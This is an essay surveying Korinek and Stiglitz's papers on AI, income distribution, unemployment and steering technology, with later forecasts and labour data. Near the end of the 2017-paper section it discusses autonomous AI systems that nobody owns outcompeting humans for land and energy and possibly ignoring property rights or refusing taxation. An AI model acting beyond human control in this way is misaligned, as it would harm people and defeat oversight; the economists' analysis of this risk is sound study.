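# Korinek and Stiglitz on artificial intelligence, inequality and unemployment, 2017–2021

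## What the authors assumed about how fast and how far AI would go

Between 2017 and 2021 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz wrote three main papers on what happens to wages, jobs and poor countries when machines can do human work. Stiglitz teaches at Columbia University, shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets where some people know more than others, and was chief economist of the World Bank in the late 1990s. Korinek grew up in Austria, taught himself programming as a teenager and took his doctorate at Columbia in 2007, according to Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. He worked on financial crises until he turned to AI in 2015. He is now a professor at the University of Virginia. According to Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he also heads research on transformative AI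 at Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most advanced models.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz ask whether the people who gain from AI can compensate the people who lose. A book version followed in 2019. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2020), they take up the case where compensation fails, and ask how governments and entrepreneurs could push innovation toward technologies that raise the demand for workers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), they turn to the world economy and consider what happens when the winners live in one country and the losers in another.

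### The vocabulary

A factor of production is an input, usually labor, capital or land, that earns income for its owner when firms use it to make things. In a competitive market, a factor is paid its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit brings. Suppose ten workers on a farm harvest 100 tonnes of wheat and an eleventh would raise the harvest to 106. The marginal product of labor is then 6 tonnes, and no farmer will pay the eleventh worker more than the value of 6 tonnes. Since the workers are interchangeable, the first ten cannot demand more either. A harvesting machine might raise the total to 150 tonnes but leave an extra worker only 2 tonnes to add, so wages could fall even as the farm became richer.

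An innovation is labor-saving if it makes employers want less labor at the going wage, and labor-using if it makes them want more. In 2021 Korinek and Stiglitz used this distinction to determine whether wages will fall or rise. A labor-augmenting innovation makes each hour of work more productive, but it may not benefit workers. If a typist with a word processor does the work of two, and nobody wants more typing, employers need fewer typists. In 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz used "labor-augmenting" more loosely, as the opposite of labor-saving. The extreme case is worker-replacing progress, where machines are perfect substitutes for human workers.

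A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Rent here means income beyond what is needed to get someone to supply the effort or resource that earns it. If an inventor would have done the work for $1 million but receives $1 billion, the other $999 million is rent, and a government could in principle tax it all away without losing the invention.

### Speed and direction in 2017

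In 2017 Korinek and Stiglitz argued that the amount of disruption to expect from AI depends on how fast it progresses and whether it saves labor.

Korinek and Stiglitz looked at productivity statistics to gauge how fast AI would enter the economy. Measured productivity had grown slowly for years, even as Google searches for "artificial intelligence" quadrupled in four years. They reasoned that if AI entered the economy at the pace suggested by productivity growth, the transition would be slower than the mechanization of the 1950s to 1970s and might not be very disruptive.

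They saw three ways this could prove wrong. First, statisticians might be missing improvements in quality. Korinek and Stiglitz gave this little weight, since the best estimates put the error at a few tenths of a percentage point, and statisticians also miss declines in quality, such as worse customer service after a company automates it. Second, the effect might come late, as it had with computers. The economist Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the rise in productivity growth came only in the 1990s, after years of investment and reorganization. Third, progress might suddenly accelerate far beyond anything in the historical record, as believers in a technological singularity expect. Korinek and Stiglitz did not choose between the last two possibilities.

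Korinek and Stiglitz were bolder about the direction of AI, which they thought "more likely to substitute for human labor" in the economy as a whole. They granted that it would complement some jobs, such as those of the people who apply it to problems, but in some of their models they assumed that it replaces workers outright. Some people instead expected AI mainly to assist workers, and preferred to speak of "IA", for intelligence-assisting innovation.

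They offered little evidence for this in the paper. A footnote cites the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who warned that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation, and lists fields where AI had supposedly overtaken people already. Frey and Osborne were estimating which jobs computers could technically take over. For those jobs to be lost, employers would also have to find the machines cheaper, and customers and regulators would have to accept them.

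Korinek and Stiglitz discussed dates at the end of the paper, in a section on superhuman AI that they called "somewhat more speculative". The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the whole range of intellectual work, for as early as 2029. They took a median expert estimate of around 2040 to 2050 from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which also reported that most experts gave a 90% probability to human-level AI within this century. A minority thought it would never come.

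Korinek and Stiglitz adopted none of these dates. They wrote that the predictions oblige economists to think seriously about AGI, but warned that following the discussion took "a certain suspension of disbelief". They did expect that computing power per dollar, which had been doubling roughly every two years, would probably keep growing at that rate for several decades.

Korinek and Stiglitz's formal models contain no dates. In them, a machine that perfectly replaces a worker has the same effect on wages whether it arrives in 2029 or 2090. Pace matters for the transition, because people can retrain and firms can reorganize if change comes slowly. In their conclusion, they warned that rapid change could leave people worse off, and added that a society can accommodate faster innovation if it does more to help those left behind.

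### From "speculative" to a ten percent argument

Korinek and Stiglitz were more cautious in August 2020. They opened with the 47% figure again, now with a horizon of "the next decade or two", and cited technologists who expected AI to pass human intelligence within several decades and do every job for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. "Such alarmist predictions are of course speculative", they wrote, but they said economists should still think harder about the direction of progress. They now treated that direction as something for a society to choose rather than something to forecast.

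By February 2021, Korinek and Stiglitz were giving this uncertainty its own section, which set out three views of what AI might turn out to be. The economist Robert Gordon thinks that recent inventions matter less than indoor toilets and electricity did, and that growth will be slower than in the past century. Others see AI as a general-purpose technology that, like the steam engine, raises productivity in every sector. The radical view, which Korinek and Stiglitz traced to the mathematician John von Neumann, is that AI systems will learn to design better versions of themselves. Human labor might then become redundant, meaning that the marginal product of at least the less skilled workers would no longer cover subsistence.

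Korinek and Stiglitz also cited a wider range of job-loss estimates, from 9% of jobs (the OECD) through 20–25% (the consultancy Bain) to almost half (Frey and Osborne, and the McKinsey Global Institute). The OECD's estimate is lower than Frey and Osborne's largely because Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, whereas the OECD's researchers looked at the tasks inside individual jobs, and most jobs contain something that is hard to automate. Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that the share of jobs lost was the right measure, because losses would probably fall first on unskilled and routine work, and even 9% would hurt if it were concentrated there.

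Given this uncertainty, Korinek and Stiglitz argued that economists should focus on technology that could make a large part of the workforce unnecessary, even if the probability of significant labor-saving innovation were just 10%. An economy can absorb a technology that shifts 2% of income from one group to another without much trouble, since such shifts happen all the time, but it might not absorb one that displaces so many workers. What economists learn from studying the extreme case will also help in milder ones. Korinek and Stiglitz did not themselves consider it a low-probability event.

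The argument for preparing seems right, within limits. It holds whether the probability is 5%, 10% or 30%, so it doesn't depend on agreeing on a forecast first. But it assumes that the harm would be large and that preparation would help, and it doesn't establish how much a finance minister should spend now on a danger that may be decades away.

They also returned to the productivity puzzle. They still attributed it partly to a long lag, because AI was then influential in only a few sectors, such as advertising, and the rest of the economy needed new skills and new ways of working before it could benefit. But they now also attributed it to mismeasurement, which they had nearly dismissed in 2017, because people get many digital services in exchange for their attention and GDP leaves out most of that benefit.

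### Radiologists and drivers

In a 2017 footnote, Korinek and Stiglitz listed driving and many applications of radiology, the reading of medical scans, among the fields in which human intelligence had "recently become inferior". The claim about driving was premature. By 2021 they described driverless trucks as "always a few years in the future", and pointed out that truckers also load, unload and fill orders. Driverless taxis have since begun to carry paying passengers in several American cities, so the claim looks more accurate now than it did in 2017, though driving a taxi in a mapped city is a narrower task than driving in general.

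Radiology is the more instructive case, because AI did become good at reading scans and radiologists are still at work. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists. "For now, we still very much need them", Korinek said in April 2026 on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What impact will AI have on jobs and the economy?* He gave several reasons why hospitals might keep human radiologists even if a machine could do the whole job, including regulation, legal liability and patients who want to talk to a person. He and Stiglitz had already moved toward this position in 2021, when they wrote that AI might diagnose better than a doctor and still not replace the doctor who has to explain the diagnosis. The 2017 footnote combined the claim that a machine beats people at a task with the claim that it can take over their job, and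 only the first has held up for radiology.

### Where things stand in December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) noted in January that this time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 in its first dataset. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and shows some capabilities still growing exponentially.

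METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of how long they are. When a blogger reworked METR's method to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way (ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026). Models also do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful.

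The inputs to AI have grown faster than the Moore's law rate assumed in 2017, a doubling every two years, or about 1.4-fold a year. In *Transformative AI*, his slides for a Bank of England lecture, Korinek (2026) puts the growth of computing power behind frontier models at more than fourfold a year and the improvement in algorithms' efficiency at 2.5-fold, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. This comparison somewhat overstates the speedup, since Moore's law concerns computing power per dollar and companies have also been spending many more dollars.

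Productivity growth looks much as it always has. US output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth in that quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6% in the first estimate, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures vary widely. Korinek puts the norm for almost the past 200 years at 2 to 3%. "From big macro perspectives, you can't really see AI anywhere yet", he told Cole in September.

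This exposes a weakness in the 2017 paper, in which Korinek and Stiglitz judged the pace of AI by productivity statistics, as if technology and the economy changed at the same speed. AI has since advanced faster than the economy has changed. Of their three alternatives to a mild transition, a delayed effect fits the evidence best so far, though it can't be told apart from a small effect until the delay ends. One plausible reason for a delay is that AI needs robots to do physical work. Korinek estimates that purely cognitive work makes up only 10 to 20% of the economy, and that everything else requires at least some physical action.

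In 2021 the authors worried most about unskilled labor, but AI has unexpectedly improved fastest at coding and mathematics. When Korinek models the effects of AI now, he starts with the displacement of cognitive workers.

Forecasters still disagree widely, though less about AI itself than they did. Lee (2026), in *AGI 시대는 유토피아인가 디스토피아인가*, reports a May 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which experts gave a median date of 2030 for AI that can do 80% of software tasks of eight hours or more, and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) gave 2028. Kurzweil's date of 2029 for AGI no longer looks eccentric, although the survey doesn't confirm it, because its milestone is narrower than AGI.

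The wider disagreement is about growth. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but still call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a reasonable baseline, which would itself be enormous. By Korinek's account, the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only 0.07% a year to GDP over a decade, though that estimate dates from around 2024, when models were much weaker. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly the whole range without choosing a single forecast. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In its extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.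 Korinek said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two should show how quickly capabilities and adoption are rising.

### Korinek's own dates

Outside the joint papers, Korinek has given dates for powerful AI, and they have moved closer. He told Sablik that in 2015 he expected very powerful AI within a couple of decades. A chatbot demonstration in September 2022 left him "quite blown away" and convinced that general-purpose systems would come much sooner. In December 2023, Korinek's *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023) set out three scenarios, business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five, and gave each a probability above 10%. His baseline was the 20-year case, which puts AGI in 2043, inside the range that he and Stiglitz had taken from Bostrom. His slides of October 2024, JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the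 Age of AI* (2024), shortened the fast case to three to five years. By April 2025 the fast case was two to five years, the slow case was 10 to 20, and he was saying that "we've reached AGI, subject to context window limits" (limits on how much text a model can take in at once). The Darden School of Business attributes the change to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. One of them took 53 seconds to do a derivation that had taken his co-author two and a half hours. In September 2025 he guessed that the AI companies were "not too wrong" about their published timelines. In April 2026 he told Clearer Thinking that some sort of takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself and raises productivity, was "quite likely" in the next couple of years. He was relatively certain that growth of around 10% would follow, but could not say whether in three years or ten. Korinek now works for Anthropic,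 which sells AI, and readers may want to discount his forecasts for that reason, but the largest jump in his views came in 2022, and his biography in the 2023 article lists no tie to the company.

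## The 2017 paper: wages, compensation and unemployment when machines replace workers

Korinek and Stiglitz wrote in 2017 that economists set themselves "too easy a goal" when they say only that technological progress can make everybody better off, and that economists should also explain how. Their own explanation began with a kind of insurance that nobody has ever been able to buy.

### Redistribution as missing insurance

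In a perfect insurance market, people could buy cover before they knew whether they would be workers or innovators. All of them would buy it, because any of them might end up with skills that a machine makes worthless. When the machine came, the winners would pay the losers under those contracts, and nobody would have a reason to oppose the machine.

Real workers have no such policy. They would have had to buy it generations ago, because insurance against AI becomes expensive once the danger is clear. But insurers can't easily write a contract on something nobody has invented. The natural sellers would be the people who stand to gain from AI. They know more about the technology than the buyers do, and they would have less reason to innovate if they had already promised away their gains.

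Korinek and Stiglitz therefore treat redistribution as a replacement for the missing market. On this view, a politician who opposes compensation in the name of free markets misunderstands what an ideal free market would do. This is a good answer to the charge that compensation is inefficient, but a weaker appeal to the winners, who may not feel bound by a contract they would have signed but never did.

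Without the insurance, a lot depends on what it costs to move money from winners to losers. If transfers cost nothing, a technology that raises output can leave everyone better off, but only if someone makes the transfers. Korinek and Stiglitz call Luddism, the machine-breaking movement of early industrial England, a rational response for workers who lose and get no compensation. A token payment might not win workers over either. In experiments where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or refuse, people often refuse a split they find unfair, even though they then get nothing.

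If transfers are costly, for example because high taxes discourage investment, the gains from an innovation may run out before the losers are fully compensated. The losers then have good reason to oppose the technology. Korinek and Stiglitz think governments can usually avoid this, because they can change patent law, antitrust policy and public spending as well as taxes. Where markets work badly enough, an innovation can leave everybody worse off, no matter how little the transfers cost.

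### Machine labor and human wages

Innovation raises inequality in two ways. First, innovators earn a surplus, and part of it is rent whenever few others could have done the same. Korinek and Stiglitz would share it more widely through taxes, antitrust enforcement and public research, and they doubt this would reduce innovation much. Second, innovation changes what other people can earn from their labor, land and capital, even if they had no part in the invention.

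Their main model concerns these changes in earnings. Output Y depends on capital K and on total labor, which is human labor H plus machine labor M:

Y = F(K, H + M)

Because the formula simply adds H and M, one machine worker is a perfect substitute for one human. The model also assumes constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output. In that case, paying every input its marginal product uses up the whole output. Writing L for total labor, F_L for the wage and F_K for the return on a unit of capital:

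L·F_L + K·F_K = Y

Now add one machine worker. Output rises by F_L, and the machine earns F_L, so there is nothing extra for anyone else to share. But labor has become more plentiful, which lowers the wage, and capital has become relatively scarce, which raises its return. These two effects must cancel:

L·F_LL + K·F_KL = 0

Here F_LL is the change in the wage and F_KL is the change in the return on each unit of capital. At the margin, owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose.

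Suppose, for example, that output is the square root of K times L, and the economy starts with 100 units of capital and 100 human workers.

| | Output | Human wages | Machines' earnings | Capital income | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines, capital 100 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 44 machines, capital 100 | 120 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 60 | 35% |
| 44 machines, capital 144 | 144 | 50 | 22 | 72 | 35% |

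The 44 machines raise output by a fifth, but human wages fall by 8.3 while capital income rises by 10. The other 1.7 of that rise comes from the early machines, whose earnings fall as later ones arrive. A tax of 8.3 on capital's windfall would compensate the workers in full and still leave the owners of capital better off. If the machines earn only enough to cover their own cost, society's net gain is 1.7, much less than the 10 transferred to capital.

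Higher returns encourage people to build more capital. Once it reaches 144, each worker has as much capital to work with as before, and the wage recovers completely. The human share of income stays at about 35%, because machines now do much of the work. Korinek and Stiglitz thought this outcome "would not be too bad for workers", provided workers care about their absolute income rather than how it compares with other people's. They also warned that the rest of the capital stock may take decades to catch up.

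### Can new technology lower the average wage?

Caselli and Manning were more optimistic in *Robot Arithmetic* (2017). Workers receive whatever output is left after firms have paid for their capital. If technology raises output while the interest rate stays the same, more should be left for workers. Caselli and Manning prove that the average wage rises, though some groups of workers can still lose, as long as investment goods, such as machinery, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Most data suggest that investment goods have become relatively cheaper.

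This contradicts the 2017 paper less than it seems to. Caselli and Manning compare economies that have finished adjusting, so they leave out the period in which Korinek and Stiglitz expect wages to fall. They also say their method is poorly suited to robots identical to people, which is the case Korinek and Stiglitz model.

Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the optimistic result to a 1965 book by Herbert Simon, who wondered why workers should fare better than horses had. In a comment on the post, the economist Ben Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had found that the result no longer holds if the supply of capital is less than perfectly elastic, meaning that savers supply more only for a higher return. In the example above, if savers stopped at 121 units of capital instead of 144, human wages would recover only to 45.8.

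Tyler Cowen discussed the 2017 paper at the conference where Korinek and Stiglitz presented it. In his published comment, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which doesn't mention the paper, he points out that a robot that lowers your pay also lowers the price of what you buy. An extra copy of a piece of software costs almost nothing, so the poor may gain a lot as consumers. But the model above already measures wages in goods, so a general fall in prices doesn't make workers in it better off. They benefit only if the things they buy fall in price more than most other goods, and housing, one of their largest expenses, may not because it requires land.

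### Land, and who can pay the compensation

Wages do not recover if the other input is land, because nobody can build more of it. If the example uses 100 units of land instead of capital, and machine workers multiply until total labor reaches 400, output doubles to 200, but human wages fall from 50 to 25 while landowners' income rises from 50 to 100. According to Korinek and Stiglitz's slides for a Washington conference, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution* (2018), the wage falls until it equals the cost of using a machine, which may be less than a person needs to live on.

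Land also matters outside production. Even if wages do not fall, rich landlords and investors may take the best places near the city center and leave workers with long commutes.

But land is also easy to tax without doing damage. If the government takes 25 of the landowners' extra 50 and gives it to workers, workers are back where they started, landowners are still 25 ahead, and the amount of land is unchanged. This is why Korinek and Stiglitz believed that even full replacement of human labor could be a Pareto improvement. In principle they are right, but governments tax such rents much less than theory recommends. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, attribute this to politics and the difficulty of identifying pure rents.

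Capital is harder to tax. Korinek and Stiglitz noted that their tax has to fall on old capital, which earns a windfall, and spare new capital, which people might otherwise not build. They put this caveat in a parenthesis, but it is more serious than that suggests. In the example, the wage recovers only because investors add 44 new units of capital. Those investors have just watched the government tax the previous investors by surprise, and may reasonably expect it to tax them too.

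Korinek and Lockwood decide against taxing existing capital directly, partly for this reason and partly because owners could call it expropriation. They prefer a consumption tax. A constant rate of 25% has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages and on the wealth people hold when the tax begins, and it doesn't penalize saving. It doesn't entirely remove the problem of trust, because an unexpected increase is still a hidden levy on existing wealth.

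Stiglitz is less worried about taxing capital. In the webinar transcript *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, published by GovAI, he grants that in some models the tax reduces investment so much that workers end up poorer. But he says a government can spend the revenue on education and infrastructure, which raise wages.

Cowen suspects that Western democracy may not survive if most of national income passes through the government, because whoever controls the source of that income can buy off the opposition. Brunei and Qatar, both monarchies, already resemble a country living off robots, since foreigners do much of the labor and citizens receive a lot of money from the state. Two small oil states are weak evidence, but Korinek and Stiglitz's solution depends on the politics of redistribution, which their paper leaves out. According to the Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act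 Now*, Cowen and Stiglitz both signed a statement that AI could bring untold riches and large-scale job displacement.

### Patents combined with a capital tax

Governments can't always make direct transfers, so Korinek and Stiglitz also considered changing the length of patents as a second-best policy, meaning the best available when the ideal one is out of reach. Shorter patents spread the benefits of worker-replacing machines sooner by letting competition lower prices, but they may slow innovation because innovators have less reason to develop the machines.

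In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the number of machine workers rises with the length of patents, and the supply of capital falls as the tax on it rises. Workers receive their wages plus the revenue from the tax. Starting from no patents, the government can lengthen them a little and raise the tax just enough to keep workers as well off as before. This works as long as the tax doesn't reduce the supply of capital too much. In the worked example, a tax of 8.3 spread over 100 units of capital leaves each unit earning 0.517, more than the 0.5 it earned before the machines were introduced. The model doesn't let this higher return offset the tax's effect on the supply of capital, because it makes that supply depend on the tax alone.

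Patent length is probably a weaker tool for AI than for medicines, since AI companies can protect a model by keeping it secret. Korinek and Stiglitz expected a related problem with network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it, because these can keep a company dominant after its patent expires. They also proposed taxing such a company's monopoly profits.

### Why machines might cause unemployment

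In the model so far, everyone who wants a job has one, even if it pays badly. Korinek and Stiglitz add two explanations for unemployment.

One reason machines may cause unemployment is that wages may not fall far enough. Employers often pay more than they have to because workers who feel cheated put in less effort, and a pay cut feels especially unfair while the owners are getting rich. Employers want fewer workers at the higher wage. In the extreme case, the market wage falls below what people need to eat and stay healthy, so nobody could do the job properly for that pay.

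Jobs may also disappear faster than people can find new ones. Korinek and Stiglitz's example is the Great Depression. Farming had become much more productive, so food prices collapsed, and farmers' incomes and the value of their farms fell too. Many farmers could not afford to move to a city or learn a trade, and could not borrow the money. They also stopped buying manufactured goods, which put city workers out of work. Government spending during the Second World War ended this by moving people to the cities and training them for factory work. This account relies on a model that Stiglitz helped to build, and most economists give more weight to bank failures and the shrinking money supply. It still shows how a labor-saving invention could hurt even people in other industries.

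Goolsbee (2019), in *Public Policy in an AI Economy*, is less worried about unemployment. A century of automation destroyed huge numbers of jobs without raising long-run unemployment. If self-driving vehicles eliminated all 3.5 million American driving jobs over 15 years, about 19,000 drivers would lose their jobs each month, in an economy where 5.1 million people already leave or lose a job every month. Goolsbee concedes that the effect would be significant if the same losses happened over two years. The calculation also covers only one group of occupations, and AI may affect many at once.

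### What US data have shown

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of payroll records that the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in August 2025. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% in relative terms since generative AI came into wide use, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Pay barely changed, which fits Korinek and Stiglitz's view that employers may cut jobs before they cut wages. AI is a plausible but unproven cause of the decline. The economists allowed for shocks that hit a whole company, such as higher interest rates, but employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer beginners after the pandemic hiring boom.

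In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the labor market as a whole. The two findings are compatible because, as Goolsbee's arithmetic shows, an entire occupation can disappear without much effect on national unemployment. A stable overall rate is therefore little evidence of whether AI is displacing particular groups.

The labor share is an even worse test of the 2017 model. It has been falling in the United States since around 2000, long before chatbots were in use. Stiglitz mainly blames weaker labor laws and unions, and companies with more market power can also keep more of what they earn. A further decline would fit both the model and these explanations.

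### Should governments pay people to work?

Korinek and Stiglitz argued that if jobs also give people dignity and something to do, subsidizing jobs is better than sending everyone a basic income. They were not sure that people would always need jobs for this, since most people live meaningful lives after they retire.

Korinek has since narrowed the argument. If people enjoy work and know it, they will take a badly paid job without a subsidy. Korinek and Lockwood therefore favor tying payments to work only if work has benefits that people fail to take into account, such as social stability or a daily structure they would miss more than they expect. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, still leans toward subsidies, including for meaningful tasks that pay nothing today. Cowen warns that a job too obviously invented to keep someone busy may lower that person's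 status.

Another reason Stiglitz opposes a basic income for the next 30 or 40 years is that he thinks replacing fossil fuels and repairing infrastructure will need all the available labor, even if AI advances very quickly. His argument assumes people will remain useful for such work, but in the 2017 model a machine worker could do it equally well.

### Superintelligence and the competition for resources

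At the end of the 2017 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz consider machines that are more intelligent than people. In one scenario, humans enhance themselves with technology. The rich buy the best enhancements and become far more productive, which lets them afford still better ones. Korinek and Stiglitz compare these enhancements with health care, which some countries treat as a right and others ration largely by price. They find it hard to see how a society could stop the gap from growing unless it acts early to equalize access.

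In the other scenario, AI systems act on their own behalf and nobody owns them. Korinek and Stiglitz draw on Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population grows until the food supply limits it. AI systems also need resources to survive and multiply, mainly energy and materials. Every year they get better at turning these into more AI, while human reproduction hardly changes.

At first, people gain from cheap goods and rapid growth. Later the AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people can't afford them. The human population can shrink without anyone starving if many couples have fewer children because of the price of a home and an education.

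Korinek and Stiglitz doubted that anyone could reliably stop AI research in time, so they proposed protecting what people already own. If humans could not sell their land and other scarce resources to AI systems, rising prices would not drive them out. People would be tempted to sell, because they may be less patient than machines and the machines could offer more than any human buyer. For energy, which people use up, Korinek and Stiglitz suggested giving them permanent rights to a yearly supply, or an income that rises with resource prices.

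A ban on selling does not help people who own no land. Giving everyone some land, or shares in a national investment fund, as Cowen suggested, would have to come first. Korinek and Stiglitz also admitted in a footnote that their plan fails if superintelligent machines do not respect property rights.

The same difficulty affects Korinek's more recent proposal, made with Lockwood, to tax the capital of autonomous AI systems each year, much as a forester harvests part of a growing forest. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4%. Weinzierl asks why AI systems beyond human control would allow anyone to tax them.

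## Steering innovation toward workers: the 2020 model and its 2025–26 revision

The compensation that Korinek and Stiglitz proposed in 2017 needs a government that can tax the winners and pay the losers. *Steering Technological Progress* (2020) assumes that the government can't move money between people at all and can only influence which technologies companies develop, so that workers earn more in the first place. This is an extreme assumption, and Korinek and Stiglitz said that real governments fall somewhere in between. But they doubted that a country could sustain very large transfers politically if AI displaced much of its workforce, and they thought that jobs give people identity, pride and meaning as well as an income.

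Korinek and Stiglitz have been revising the paper for six years. In the 2025 and 2026 versions, they are less hopeful than in the first and discuss the point at which steering stops working.

### A tax on technology

In the model, people own different amounts of labor and capital, and each factor earns its marginal product. A number, A, describes the technology that firms use. A higher A might mean that machines do more of the tasks. If transfers were free, the government would choose the A that gives the most output and then redistribute that output. Competitive firms choose the same A in pursuit of profit, so the government would have no reason to interfere with their choice.

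Without transfers, the technology that gives the most output may leave workers poor. The government then wants to tax A at the rate

τ = −F_ℓA × Cov(u′, ℓ)

F_ℓA is the change in a factor's pay when A rises a little. Marginal utility, u′, is the value of one more dollar to a person, which is higher for the poor. The covariance is positive if the people who own a lot of the factor tend to be poor, as with unskilled labor, and negative if they tend to be rich, as with capital. The tax formula multiplies F_ℓA by the covariance for each factor and adds up the results. Because of the minus sign, an innovation that raises unskilled wages tends to get a negative tax, or a subsidy.

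Steering leaves the owners of capital worse off, which the government accepts because it gives more weight to the gains of the poor. Unlike the compensation schemes of 2017, steering is therefore not a Pareto improvement.

### Automating fewer tasks

One of the paper's examples is an economy in which capital does a fraction A of the tasks and workers do the rest. Output is

Y = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A)

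Capital owners receive the fraction A of output and workers receive the remainder. With 0.4 units of capital and 0.6 units of labor, the results are:

| Tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Capital owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 30% | 0.979 | 0.685 | 0.294 |
| 17% | 0.883 | 0.733 | 0.150 |

Firms left to themselves automate 40% of tasks, which maximizes output. Reducing this to 30% lowers output by about 2% but raises workers' income by 14%. Capital owners lose 0.106 and workers gain 0.085, about a fifth less than the owners lose. Taxing capital would therefore be better than limiting automation if the government could do it while wasting less than a fifth of the money.

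Lighter steering wastes much less. Reducing automation from 40% to 39% wastes only about 2% of what the owners lose, because output hardly changes near its peak. This is a good reason to steer a little even where the government can also redistribute. Workers gain nothing from pushing automation below about 17%, because they then lose more from the fall in output than they gain from their larger share.

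The example probably understates the cost of steering, because it keeps the amount of capital at 0.4 however little that capital earns. At 30% automation, its owners have lost more than a quarter of their income, and some would save less or invest elsewhere. But the government can steer without holding machines back, since, as Korinek and Stiglitz point out, inventing new tasks for people also lowers the automated fraction.

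### When better machines help workers

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can replace one input with another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, and firms respond by using 0.5% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. Capital and labor are complements if the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Korinek and Stiglitz think it more plausible that they are complements in the economy as a whole.

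If workers and machines are complements, a government that wants to help workers should improve the machines rather than the workers. In a bakery, for example, better ovens leave the owner short of bakers, so the owner bids up their pay. If the bakers get faster instead, they have to wait for an oven, and the oven's owner collects most of the gain. The table shows the size of the effect when the elasticity is 0.5, workers receive 60% of income and the amounts of labor and capital are fixed.

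| A 1% improvement in | Output | Wages | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | +0.4% | +0.8% | −0.2% |
| Workers | +0.6% | +0.2% | +1.2% |

This fits awkwardly with the paper's main example of a labor-friendly innovation, the intelligent assistant. Korinek and Stiglitz give the examples of augmented-reality headsets that guide a factory worker through a complicated job, software that shows call-center staff how upset a caller sounds, and navigation systems. They class these as labor-augmenting, which puts them in the bottom row, where wages rise but the return on capital rises six times as much.

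Labor-augmenting progress alone lowers wages outright only if the elasticity of substitution is below capital's share of income, which is 0.4 here. The paper gives a threshold of 1 for an elasticity "of substitution/demand for labor", which conflates two measures. That threshold is correct for the elasticity of labor demand, the percentage by which employers increase hiring when wages fall by 1%.

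Ride-hailing shows why demand matters. The apps cut the time that drivers spend looking for passengers, so the same drivers can offer more rides. If lower fares don't attract enough extra passengers, each driver earns less. Korinek and Stiglitz thought this had probably happened, and that the apps had also made taxi drivers' knowledge less valuable. In their slides of January 2022, Korinek and Stiglitz credited Google Maps with enabling millions of people to earn money as drivers, and contrasted it with Waymo's driverless cars, which threaten to put millions out of work. But navigation systems can also hurt experienced taxi drivers by letting newcomers compete with them.

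The case for improving machines also depends on the elasticity staying low. The machine workers of the 2017 model are perfect substitutes for people, so the elasticity between them is infinite, and improving the machines pushes wages down. The 2022 slides include an intermediate case, in which scientists can work either on automation or on making the whole economy more efficient. In that case, more automation research lowers unskilled wages if machines can replace unskilled workers easily enough. If AI is raising the elasticity, advice based on past estimates could be harmful.

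### Assistants and new tasks

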